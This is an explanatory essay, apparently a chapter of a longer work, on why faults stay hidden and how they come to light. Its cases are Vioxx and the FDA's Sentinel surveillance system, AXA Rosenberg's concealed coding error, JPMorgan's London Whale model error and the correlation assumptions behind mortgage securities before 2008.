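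Action took far longer. The FDA's new precautions came 25 months after VIGOR's results, and the withdrawal came after 54 months. During that time nobody completed a large trial designed to measure the heart risk, although this was plainly the question to answer.

Merck's best defence is that good trials are slow. APPROVe was already recruiting patients in 2000, and a new three-year trial would not have finished much sooner. But Merck could have had an answer faster by studying people at ordinary risk. APPROVe settled the matter with 72 events. At the Tennessee rate, and with a doubled risk for half the patients, a trial of about 4,100 people would produce 72 heart attacks in a single year. (Doctors might well have refused to give a suspect drug to people with heart disease. That would have been an argument for warning the ones already taking it.)

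Randomised trials revealed the fault in Vioxx, and both the company and the regulator had the results, so the drug is a poor example of a fault that professionals couldn't see. The weak point was deciding how to act on ambiguous evidence, which was left to a company earning billions from the drug and an agency that had approved it. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault.

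### Sentinel

Graham's study covered patients up to the end of 2001, but he didn't present it until August 2004. In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a faster, permanent system of active surveillance. The agency built Sentinel, which uses the claims that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers.

The insurers keep their own records. When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's staff send each insurer the same computer program, and the insurer runs it and returns only summary results. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) reports that the network covered 128.7 million currently enrolled people in April 2024.

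With that many patients, bias is a bigger obstacle than chance. Suppose one percent of them took a drug that raised the rate of heart attacks by 34 percent, from a normal rate of one in 100 a year. In a single month, about 1,070 heart attacks would be expected without the drug, and the drug would add about 365, 11 times the typical random variation. But in Graham's study, the people on celecoxib already had more heart disease than the people on rofecoxib, and he had to adjust for it. An increase of a third can easily come from an unrecorded difference between patients, and adding more patients doesn't remove that bias.

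The FDA has had useful but modest results from Sentinel. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies, lists 784 analyses completed since 2016, which contributed to 12 changes in drug labels and one withdrawal. Many of the analyses only described how people used a drug, so the small number of changes doesn't mean that most of them failed. Between 2022 and 2024, 17 studies also helped the agency decide that a suspected problem needed no action, which can keep a good medicine available to patients.

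Sentinel has been more useful for checking suspected drug risks than for finding new ones. In one case, FDA staff read a published report about an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low on a beta-blocker, a type of heart medicine sometimes used to treat birthmarks. They used Sentinel to study beta-blocker use and low blood sugar in children, combined the results with other evidence, and changed the warnings for all beta-blockers. A doctor's observation started the process, much as it might have in 1961, but the FDA now had a way to follow it up.

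The agency has also begun searching for harms that nobody suspects. A program called TreeScan tests thousands of diagnoses at once to find any that are unusually common after people start a drug. The FDA had done this for eight drugs by December 2025. By the end of 2024, two of the searches had produced alerts that staff thought worth a formal look, but they closed both at the first stage. That may mean the eight drugs are safe or that the method isn't sensitive enough, and eight drugs are too few to tell which.

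Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA decided in 134 cases that Sentinel's main system could not adequately study a safety concern. The Sentinel Operations Center attributes many of these gaps to insurance claims, which seldom include laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some of these gaps would have mattered for Vioxx. Claims don't show whether someone buys aspirin or naproxen without a prescription. They may also miss a fatal heart attack at home. Three of the concerns that Sentinel could not adequately study involved heart problems for which it lacked data on causes of death. In 2024 its managers linked the records of Medicare and Medicaid patients to the national death index, which should help fill in those data.

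Sentinel's immediate future looks uncertain. In March 2026 the FDA gave Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, which runs the system, a temporary contract worth up to $31.7 million. It could last until September 2027, according to the contract tracker HigherGov (2026). The FDA's notice, reproduced in BidPulsar's *Intent to Sole Source for Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract*, says the agency needed the contract to prevent a lapse until companies could compete for a long-term one. Under the planned successor, Sentinel 3.0, FDA employees would run the analyses instead of contractors, and the agency has proposed funding ten posts for this work. It may struggle to fill them. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported in November that the agency was still short of staff after a mass departure the year before.

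### A third of new drugs

Vioxx was an extreme case, but safety problems after approval are common. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted an event whenever the agency issued a safety communication, added a boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American label) or saw a drug withdrawn for safety reasons. There were 123 events, and they affected 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, breaks them down:

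| Type of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Boxed warnings | 61 |
| Safety communications | 59 |
| Withdrawals | 3 |

For the drugs affected, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, as Fricker reported for the medical news site ecancer.

Not all 71 were failures of testing. No affordable trial could find a reaction that affects one patient in 20,000, and only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn from the market. In Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, Downing credits the FDA with taking its responsibility seriously but points out that many patients take a drug before its risks become clear.

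The figure doesn't measure how well surveillance works, either. It counts only the harms that the FDA found and acted on, so an agency that never looked for problems would score zero. It also measures the time to action from approval, not from the first good evidence of harm. A drug like Vioxx, with evidence after ten months and a withdrawal after 64, would look the same as one withdrawn after 64 months on evidence found a month earlier.

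Some evidence suggests that better reviews would have prevented some of these events. They were more common among drugs that the FDA approved close to its legal deadline, and among those that went through accelerated approval, which lets companies rely on early indicators of benefit. These are only associations. Drugs approved near the deadline may have been the difficult cases, and the FDA deliberately accepts more uncertainty in accelerated approval so that seriously ill people can get treatment sooner.

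An equally long follow-up of the drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 could not finish before February 2027, so the more recent evidence is partial. By the end of 2024, the FDA had chosen Sentinel to assess 26 serious risks in 11 drugs, in place of studies it might have required from the manufacturers, and had completed 16 of the assessments. The unfinished ones include a study of whether guselkumab, a psoriasis drug approved in 2017, causes lymphoma, a cancer that can take many years to appear.

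## AXA Rosenberg and JPMorgan: errors inside financial risk models

Investors often lose money, so a client may put up with a faulty investment model for years and blame the market. Similarly, doctors could not see the harm of Vioxx in their own patients because heart attacks were already common among them. At the fund manager AXA Rosenberg, a programming error distorted portfolios for 26 months before an employee found it, and the company's chairman then told the staff to keep quiet. JPMorgan reviewed and approved a new risk model in January 2012, but the model understated the danger of a portfolio that went on to lose $6.2 billion.

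### How long it takes to tell a fault from bad luck

Suppose a fund tries to match a share index, and chance alone typically moves its yearly return 4 percentage points above or below the index. A fault in its model then costs it 1 point a year. Averaging over more years reduces the effect of chance, but only with the square root of the number of years. If *σ* is the typical variation and *d* is the yearly loss, the loss reaches twice the size of the remaining chance variation after

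$$T = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{d}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2 \times 4}{1}\right)^2 = 64 \text{ years}$$

Even then, a client would have only about an even chance of seeing a shortfall that large. Over two years, a sound fund would trail the index half the time and the faulty one about 64 percent of the time, so few clients could tell the two apart.

Using daily instead of annual returns doesn't make the fault easier to detect. A year has about 250 trading days, so the fault's effect on each day is about 250 times smaller, while the noise is only about 16 times smaller. The extra observations exactly offset this weaker signal. Looking at hundreds of portfolios helps less than one might expect, because if the same model picks all their shares, their random gains and losses tend to coincide.

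A much faster method is to run two versions of a model on the same data, so that any difference in the results must come from the models rather than the market. Thomas Nicely similarly confirmed his suspicions about the Pentium by running the same calculations on an older chip.

### A mistake about percentages

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a computer model that chose shares largely without human involvement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, described the model in its *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011). One part estimated which companies were good value, and another the risks of owning them. A third part, the optimiser, weighed value against risk and recommended a portfolio.

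Some of the risks were common factors, which affect many shares at once, such as the fortunes of an industry or a country. An optimiser that ignores them may pick six oil companies that each look attractive, leaving the client badly exposed to the price of oil.

In April 2007 the company's research centre put a new version of the risk model into use. Two programmers had written the code that linked it to the optimiser. Some parts of the risk model used percentages and others used decimals, and the code failed to convert the decimals. A risk of 20 percent, passed on as 0.20, would therefore be read as 0.20 percent. Optimisers usually work with the square of risk, which would turn this hundredfold error into a ten-thousandfold one. The SEC found that the mistake had effectively eliminated the control on common factors.

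Nobody independent checked the programmers' work. The centre ran simulations before release, but these did not reveal the error, probably because a simulated portfolio can look reasonable even when the code is wrong. A more direct test would have been to raise the estimated risk of one industry sharply and see whether the optimiser bought less of that industry.

Clients complained about poor returns and about having too much money in certain industries. The second complaint was far more informative, because a poor return might be bad luck, but anyone can calculate a portfolio's exposure to an industry from its list of holdings on any day. By early 2009 these complaints had led a London team reporting to the group's chief investment officer to start testing the model.

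In June 2009 an employee at the research centre, who was working on the next version of the risk model, compared it with the existing one and traced the unexpected results to the missing conversion. By August the London team was close to finding the same error, helped by conversations with him. The company would therefore probably have found the error without him, perhaps a few months later. Client complaints and a second team gave the company another way to find it, which the XZ project never had.

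### Nine months of silence

The employee presented his findings in late June and argued for an immediate fix. Barr Rosenberg, the company's co-founder and chairman, had written the original program and owned or controlled 21 percent of the company. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), which dealt with Rosenberg alone, he said the correction should wait for the new version and told the staff not to discuss the error. When the employee asked whether the chief investment officer should know, Rosenberg said no.

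The news spread slowly:

| Date | Who learned of the error |
|---|---|
| Late June 2009 | Rosenberg and a small group at the research centre |
| Early September 2009 | The London team |
| Late November 2009 | The group's chief executive |
| 31 March 2010 | The SEC |
| 15 April 2010 | Clients |

On 24 September the investment committee approved a change that fixed the error in American portfolios, although some of its members didn't know there was an error. The fix reached other portfolios in late October or early November. At a board meeting in early October, a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. Staff meanwhile told clients that volatile markets were to blame. Clients couldn't easily disprove this, for the same reason that the fault had not been visible in returns.

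The company already required staff to tell top management about any breakdown in risk controls that cost at least $25,000. The eventual loss was about 8,700 times that amount. But only Rosenberg and a "micro group" of trusted colleagues had full access to the code, and nobody in the group was responsible for compliance. The company also told clients that its internal controls covered the research centre, but some controls, including internal audit, did not.

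Rosenberg had no good basis for believing the error was minor, because he never ordered an analysis of what it had cost. He may still have believed it, and holding a correction for the next release is a normal way to manage software. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy the company later hired, put the losses from the error at $216.8 million across 608 of the 1,421 portfolios.

The losses average about $357,000 per affected portfolio. In a $100 million portfolio, that would be roughly 0.14 percent a year, and by the earlier formula, it would take about 3,000 years of returns to tell such a loss from chance. The missing control produced unintended bets, and some may have made money, which could explain why more than half of the portfolios were not harmed.

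Most of the damage came before anyone knew about the fault. If the losses built up evenly, the delay in fixing it accounts for 10 to 14 percent of them. AXA Rosenberg's silence harmed clients more by limiting their ability to decide whether to stay than by adding to their losses. In a letter reported in Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg discovers coding error in risk program*, the company admitted that the error had not been reported in a "complete and timely manner".

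The company repaid the full loss and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted what the SEC (2011) described as a lifetime bar from the securities industry, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2012) called these its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. It took no action against one senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive about the error and later cooperated with investigators.

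The SEC's inspectors may have hastened the disclosure. The company, which had learned that an inspection was coming, told them about the error at the end of their first day on site. But it had finished its own investigation about two weeks earlier, so it might have disclosed the error anyway.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies seem to repay their debts. Bruno Iksil, who traded the portfolio, took such large positions that people in the market called him the London Whale. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013 that the face value of the portfolio's contracts had tripled in the first three months of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

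JPMorgan measured this kind of danger with value at risk, or VaR, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only five trading days in a hundred. In January 2012 the investment office's VaR rose enough to push the entire bank over its limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit because it expected a new model to bring the figure down soon. The office switched to that model on 30 January. VaR immediately appeared to fall by half (Metrick, 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*).

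Some of the fall was a mistake. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that the bank's own task force had found a formula error in a spreadsheet, which lowered the measured risk. The formula was supposed to divide the change in a price by the average of the old and new prices, but it divided by their sum. If a price rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is

$$\frac{10}{105} \approx 9.5\%$$

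and the spreadsheet's version was

$$\frac{10}{210} \approx 4.8\%$$

Every price movement that went through this formula therefore looked half as large as it was. The task force could not determine how much the error contributed to the fall in VaR. Although VaR also halved, the bank had expected a properly working new model to lower it substantially.

The model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next by hand. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force on this. It also summarises law professor James Kwak's argument that a bank will respond if a spreadsheet error makes risk look too high, but nobody has an urgent reason to check if the error makes risk look too low.

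Kwak's asymmetry can have a large effect. Suppose the bank's models contain equal numbers of errors that overstate risk and errors that understate it, and staff find 90 percent of the first kind but only 10 percent of the second. Nine in ten of the remaining errors will then understate risk, even though nobody has cheated. The traders at the investment office had a strong reason to welcome a lower risk figure, because it let them keep positions they would otherwise have had to reduce.

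### Other warnings

A wrong VaR should be much easier to catch than a small loss of return. If daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed a VaR of half the proper size on about 21 days in 100 instead of five. Over the roughly 40 trading days between the switch and the end of the trading in late March, losses should exceed a correct VaR about twice and a halved one about eight times. The chance of eight or more such days with a correct VaR is less than one in 1,000, so counting them could have exposed a fault this large within weeks.

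However, counting bad days requires accurate prices. According to the Senate report, the traders hid losses by valuing their positions too favourably, which would also have hidden some of the bad days.

Other measures showed clear warning signs. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. In late February another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, almost exactly what it lost. The office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked like garbage. On 23 March the chief investment officer, Ina Drew, learned that the portfolio had broken a different limit the day before, and Metrick reports that she stopped the trading at once.

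By then the positions were too big to sell quickly, and losses kept growing. The bank went back to its old VaR model by early May, a little over three months after abandoning it. That was faster than AXA Rosenberg, but the trading had already stopped.

Investors also found out late about the January change to the model. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure* reports the bank's argument that it had no duty to disclose the change because it had reversed it before filing its quarterly accounts in May. That may be legally correct, but the lack of disclosure left shareholders unaware that the bank had changed how it measured a fast-growing risk.

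The formula error mattered because it removed a limit when that limit might have forced somebody to act, but it did not cause the losses by itself. Traders built a huge and complicated position, and their managers let them. Even a correct VaR would have been a poor guide to the total damage, because VaR doesn't measure how bad the worst five days in a hundred can be, or how much it costs to sell when everyone knows you have to.

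### Why the bank's reviewers approved the model

The professional norm for catching such errors already existed. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge": capable people who did not build a model should examine it critically and be able to get it changed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

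Under the guidance, validation has three parts. Reviewers examine whether the model's theory and assumptions make sense. They monitor the model in use to check that it works as intended and that conditions haven't changed. They also compare its forecasts with what happened, as in the count of bad days above.

JPMorgan had a separate Model Review Group, which approved the new VaR model. The task force later found that the group had been less rigorous than it should have been, concentrating on the method and on test results supplied by the investment office. Such a review could miss errors in the spreadsheets. The task force also could not establish when the formula error first appeared, so it may have come from a manual edit made after the approval, which a single review before release could not have caught.

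The reviewers were also under pressure. On 23 January, a week before the switch, the trader who supervised the model's developer emailed him an instruction to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work as a result and became more willing to overlook operational flaws. The task force also found that some of the investment office's risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the traders, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the positions grew.

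The bank's reviewers were independent on the organisation chart but lacked the influence that the guidance asked for. AXA Rosenberg did not have even nominally independent reviewers. The 2011 guidance applied to banks, so it would not have covered a fund manager, and it came out two years after the employee discovered the error. Its principles would probably have helped with the original coding error, since nobody outside the project had checked the code. They would have done less to prevent the concealment, because the chairman himself suppressed the report.

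JPMorgan's board responded partly by strengthening its reviewers. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) lists recommendations to clarify the board's expectations for risk staff's "capabilities, stature, and independence" and to report model problems to directors more systematically. The board also halved the chief executive's 2012 pay, to $11.5 million. American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million in September 2013.

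### Does effective challenge work?

There is little public evidence on how many errors effective challenge prevents. Rejected models, like other faults caught before release, seldom leave a public record, and bank examiners keep what they see confidential. The agencies based their April 2026 revision of the guidance on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and gave no count of errors caught. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that substantial risk can remain even after rigorous validation. A bank's reviewers may also share a mistaken assumption with the rest of the industry, as happened with mortgage securities before 2008.

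Comparing two versions of a model exposed AXA Rosenberg's error, and JPMorgan found its own implementation error once people looked again. Supervisors recommend both techniques as part of validation. The two cases provide some encouraging evidence that validators can find errors this way if they look hard, but they don't show how often validators do so, especially when a profitable department is waiting for approval.

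The 2026 guidance replaced SR 11-7, which banks and their suppliers had relied on heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). It keeps effective challenge, under which reviewers should have expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it gives each bank more room to match scrutiny to a model's importance. A bank can also use a model before validation is complete if it has an urgent business need, which a trading desk will usually think it has just after breaching its risk limit. The bank should then consider extra safeguards, such as limits on use.

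Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance. The agencies had already adopted this rule for all their guidance in 2021, and they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. But under this rule, a validator who meets resistance from a trading desk can't point to the guidance as a requirement.

The guidance also narrows the definition of a model, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. JPMorgan's VaR calculation would still count as a model because it used statistical theory, but the formula error was in simple arithmetic within it. A reviewer who examined the theory and treated the spreadsheets as out of scope would repeat the mistake JPMorgan made in 2012.

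The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The agencies describe both as new and rapidly evolving, and expect each bank's existing risk practices to guide how it controls them. The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a neural network that scores loan applications. If an AI agent writes the code for a risk model, the guidance would cover the finished model but not the agent.

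## Mortgage securities: a shared assumption that failed everywhere at once

The errors at AXA Rosenberg and JPMorgan were each confined to one firm's model, so people could expose them by comparing that model with another. Such a comparison can't reveal a mistake that every firm has made. In the years before 2007, the firms that built, rated and bought American mortgage securities relied on models based on the assumption that home loans in different places would seldom default together. House prices then fell across the country, and large numbers of securities with the highest possible rating failed at almost the same time.

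### Safe slices from risky loans

A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a pool of thousands of home loans. Bankers divided each pool into slices called tranches. The borrowers' payments went to the top slice first and then to each lower slice in turn, so losses reached the bottom slice first. Coval, Jurek and Stafford explain in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that this ordering can make many of the slices far safer than the average loan in the pool.

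Three rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, graded the slices for investors. Before the crisis, 80 to 95 percent of a typical pool of risky mortgages received the top grade, triple-A. The lower slices, many of them rated BBB, were hard to sell, so bankers bought them from many pools, combined them, and sliced the result again to make a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* quotes a Credit Suisse banker who told a conference that when nobody would buy the BBB slices, "we created the investor". Most of the resulting CDO was rated triple-A too.

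A top slice loses money only if many borrowers default together, so its safety depends on how correlated their defaults are.

### From 1 in 27,000 to nearly 1 in 10

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5 percent chance of defaulting in a given year, and the top slice loses money if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, like coin flips, the chance of that is

$$P(X>15)=\sum_{k=16}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{100-k}\approx 0.000037$$

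or about 1 in 27,000.

Now suppose that one year in ten is bad. The default rate is 23 percent in bad years and 3 percent in the others, so the average is still 5 percent:

$$0.1 \times 0.23 + 0.9 \times 0.03 = 0.05$$

The chance of more than 15 defaults is about 97 percent in a bad year and negligible in any other year. The overall chance is therefore about 0.1 × 0.97, or nearly 1 in 10, which is about 2,600 times the chance for independent loans.

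Each loan is equally risky in both cases, so checking the loans one at a time would show no difference. Checking them in pairs would help only a little, because the chance that two particular loans both default is 0.25 percent if they are independent and 0.61 percent with the bad years, which still looks small.

Slicing a second time makes the mistake worse. A CDO might hold 100 lower slices from different pools, each of which loses money if more than 10 of the 100 loans in its pool default. The CDO's own top slice loses money only if more than 15 of those lower slices do. A model that treats all defaults as independent puts the chance of that below one in a trillion. But if the bad years are national, nearly all 100 lower slices lose money in the same year, and the true chance is again about 1 in 10. The rating agencies didn't assume complete independence, so they underestimated the risk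 by less than this.

### The Gaussian copula

A copula is a formula that joins separate risks into one joint probability. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, proposed using copulas for loans and bonds, by estimating how long each would last before defaulting and then linking those times together. The version that became standard uses the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and a single correlation, *ρ*. In the notation of Li (2023), in *Theoretical Problems in Credit Portfolio Modeling*, slightly simplified, it is

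$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\Phi_n\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(F_1(t_1)),\dots,\Phi^{-1}(F_n(t_n));\,\rho\right)$$

Here $F_1(t_1)$ is the chance that the first loan defaults by time $t_1$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns that chance into a position on a bell curve, and $\Phi_n$ gives the chance that all *n* loans fall below their positions when every pair has correlation *ρ*. A pool of 100 loans has 4,950 pairs, and the formula uses the same *ρ* for all of them.

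The lecture notes of Barros Luís (2019), in *Interest Rate and Credit Risk Models*, give an equivalent form that is easier to picture. Each borrower has a score made up of a common factor *M*, such as the state of the economy, and a factor particular to that borrower. A borrower whose score falls below a cut-off defaults. If the average chance of default is *p*, the chance in a given state of the economy is

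$$P(\text{default}\mid M)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,M}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

With *ρ* at zero, the economy makes no difference. The higher *ρ* is, the more a bad economy raises everybody's risk at once. For a very large pool with *p* at 5 percent, the chance that more than 15 percent of the loans default is:

| Correlation *ρ* | Chance that the top slice loses money |
|---|---|
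| 0.05 | 1 in 440 |
| 0.10 | 1 in 55 |
| 0.20 | 1 in 18 |
| 0.30 | 1 in 13 |

After the crash, Moody's adopted a correlation two to three times higher than the one it had used for CDOs. Raising the correlation by that much from 0.10 would make a loss on the top slice three to four times as likely. Even with a sensible *ρ*, the Gaussian version tends to underestimate the chance that nearly everything fails together.

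### The downgrades

Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006. Over a few days in July 2007, Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or warned that it might downgrade more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. These counts come from *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

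Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* quotes a statement from one of its hearings that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, and that 83 percent of them were later downgraded. A downgrade isn't the same as a loss, and some of those securities kept paying. But a triple-A rating is supposed to mean that serious doubt about payment is very unlikely, and such doubt arose about most of these securities.

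The harm went far beyond the investors. By the time the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and another four and a half million were in foreclosure or badly behind on their payments. The ratings were only one cause of this harm.

### Why each firm's checks looked fine

Nobody had good data on how mortgage securities behaved when house prices fell nationally. Gary Witt, a former manager in Moody's CDO unit, told the commission that Moody's had no good model for estimating the correlations, so staff "made them up" by asking analysts how closely related they thought the securities were. Moody's later adopted a model based on past records, but those came from years of rising house prices and few defaults, when the riskier kinds of mortgage were still rare.

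In the worked example, if one year in ten is bad, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) that ten years of data contain no bad year. Analysts would then see a steady default rate of 3 percent and no sign that loans fail together, and they would estimate the risk to the top slice at about 1 in 19 million. Data on a million loans would not correct this estimate, because the data would all cover the same ten years.

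Checking one agency against another wouldn't have helped much either, because S&P and Fitch worked in a similar way to Moody's. Comparing models did expose an error in how Moody's rated a different product, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), which sold insurance against company defaults and promised investors a high fixed return. Moody's gave the first CPDO its top rating in September 2006. The following January, an analyst examined why Moody's model disagreed with an investment bank's and found a coding error that had raised results by 1.5 to 3.5 steps on the rating scale. The SEC (2010) reported that the error affected just under $1 billion of CPDO notes.

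The error had gone undetected for four months. Moody's corrected the code in February 2007, but in April a committee decided to keep the old ratings, partly to protect the company's reputation. Moody's began downgrading the notes in January 2008 and cited market conditions as the reason. Investors learned of the error only when the *Financial Times* reported it in May 2008, 16 months after the analyst found it.

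The CPDO error stood out because only Moody's had made it. The agencies agreed about how strongly mortgage defaults were correlated, and their agreement looked like confirmation, although they were relying on data from the same uneventful period.

The industry also divided up the work so that no one had to examine the whole chain. Moody's analysts fed their own colleagues' ratings of the mortgage securities into the CDO model without looking at the underlying loans. Wing Chau, who managed CDOs, said he relied on the rating agencies. Michael Lamont, who had helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, said that judging the agencies' assumptions "was not what we brought to the table". An auditor at any of these firms could have found everyone doing their job as defined.

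The lists of what the CDOs owned showed one warning sign. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, found that about 75 percent of CDOs built from mortgage securities consisted of mortgages made in 2005 and 2006, and that home equity securities, among the riskiest, made up 54.7 percent of their assets. Combining hundreds of securities doesn't spread the risk much if lenders made most of the loans in the same two years, near the peak of a boom.

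### How the ratings changed the loans

The models also changed the mortgage market they were used to assess. CDOs were easy to sell because most of each one was rated triple-A, and their managers needed a constant supply of BBB slices to build more. They eventually bought nearly all the BBB slices on the market. The commission concluded that without this demand, lenders would have sold fewer mortgages and had less reason to push so hard to make them.

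The CDO managers also displaced more careful buyers. In the 1990s, bond insurers had often studied mortgage deals before guaranteeing them. The new buyers, whom Mark Adelson, then an analyst at the investment bank Nomura, called "derivatives folks", knew less about mortgages and trusted the ratings. They outbid the careful buyers, which removed a check that had worked for years.

This feedback made the failure emergent. The assumption may have been tolerable for the mortgages of the 1990s, but it became less accurate as lenders responded to the demand it had helped create. Loans made on weak terms to people who could repay only by refinancing or selling would all get into trouble once house prices stopped rising, so the true correlation between defaults was increasing while the models still reflected the past. A reviewer could have tested a rating model thoroughly when it was introduced and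 still missed this, because the loans that would make it fail did not yet exist.

### Who saw it

Several groups saw at least part of the problem. Witt, who worked at Moody's, thought the CDO model needed to deal explicitly with the growing concentration of risky mortgages. He designed a method that directly accounted for correlation, but Moody's did not apply it to CDOs for another year. He also got permission to examine the securities inside a few CDOs and check whether the assumptions were consistent, but the study never happened because a contract dispute prevented him from buying the software he needed.

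The agencies even published warnings. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* records that Moody's told Congress it had been warning about mortgage risks since July 2003, and that S&P issued a report titled "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?" in September 2005. If S&P's report counts as detection, action took 22 months, until the mass downgrades of July 2007, and the agencies kept rating new deals triple-A in the meantime. That is a generous standard, because an agency can worry about the housing market without recognising that its own triple-A ratings are wrong.

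Many of the mathematicians who used the Gaussian copula at banks knew it was flawed. In *A device for being able to book P&L*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report that five of the eight they interviewed before the crisis gave an opinion of the model, and four of the five were critical. Their main complaint was about a flaw anyone could observe. The correlation is supposed to be a property of the whole pool, but modellers had to use a different correlation for each slice to match market prices, with a higher one for the top slice. The fifth, who liked the model, acknowledged that it "doesn't have fat tails", meaning it makes extreme events too rare.

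They kept using the standard model because the rest of the bank depended on it. Banks could credit traders with a long deal's expected profit on its first day, and pay bonuses on it, only if the accountants accepted the model behind the figure. Risk managers also used the standard model to judge traders' positions. Someone who switched to a better model risked losing both the bonus and permission to trade. Alternatives appeared in the second half of the decade, but MacKenzie and Spears know of only one bank that adopted one.

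Some central bankers and economists raised the right question from outside. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned before the crisis that sliced securities might produce "unanticipated concentrations of risk". In a paper first drafted in March 2007, Coval and colleagues compared the top slices to "economic catastrophe bonds", which fail only when the whole economy is doing badly, and showed that investors were paid far too little for that risk. The mass downgrades began four months later, so there was almost no time to act on the paper.

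Investors who could profit from the fault had the strongest reason to look for it. They bought credit default swaps, which work like insurance. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a particular security fails. The buyer doesn't have to own the security, so a swap can be simply a bet against it. Kyle Bass, a Dallas fund manager who bet against subprime mortgages, later told a House committee that the agencies had used "unrealistic correlation assumptions".

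Short selling has an advantage over most internal reviews in detecting failures, because nobody can silence a short seller by threatening a bonus. But it can be a poor way to warn others, since an investor who has found a mispriced security gains by buying more protection before anyone else notices. Betting early is also expensive. In the worked example, someone who knew the exact odds and bet every year that the top slice would fail would lose the premium about nine years in ten, and would look foolish in those years.

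The bets also made the damage larger. Every swap has a seller, and bankers packaged the sellers' side into synthetic CDOs, which contained swaps instead of mortgage securities. Investors betting against mortgages therefore made new CDOs possible, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that this helped keep the market going after house prices began to fall. Goldman Sachs built nine synthetic CDOs that referred to the same mortgage security, so one pool of bad loans could cause losses in all nine.

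PIMCO, a large bond investor, stopped taking part in these deals and criticised the agencies' methods, but that did not stop the market either. Armand Pastine, an executive at the CDO manager Maxim Group, told a conference that the managers who stayed were "doing it right". Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later missed interest payments, and the agencies downgraded the other six to junk.

An organisation with authority over the whole market could have acted on these warnings. The commission singled out the Federal Reserve, which had the power to set prudent standards for mortgage lending but did not use it. Officials believed that slicing up mortgage debt had spread the risk widely, but much of it had collected in a few large firms. No single firm's records would have shown them this. Officials also had no comprehensive plan for containing the damage.

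### Incentives or models?

In *Recipe for Disaster*, a 2009 article in *Wired*, Felix Salmon blamed Li's formula and the people who ignored warnings about its limits. But the commission concluded that the crisis came from human action and inaction, not from "computer models gone haywire".

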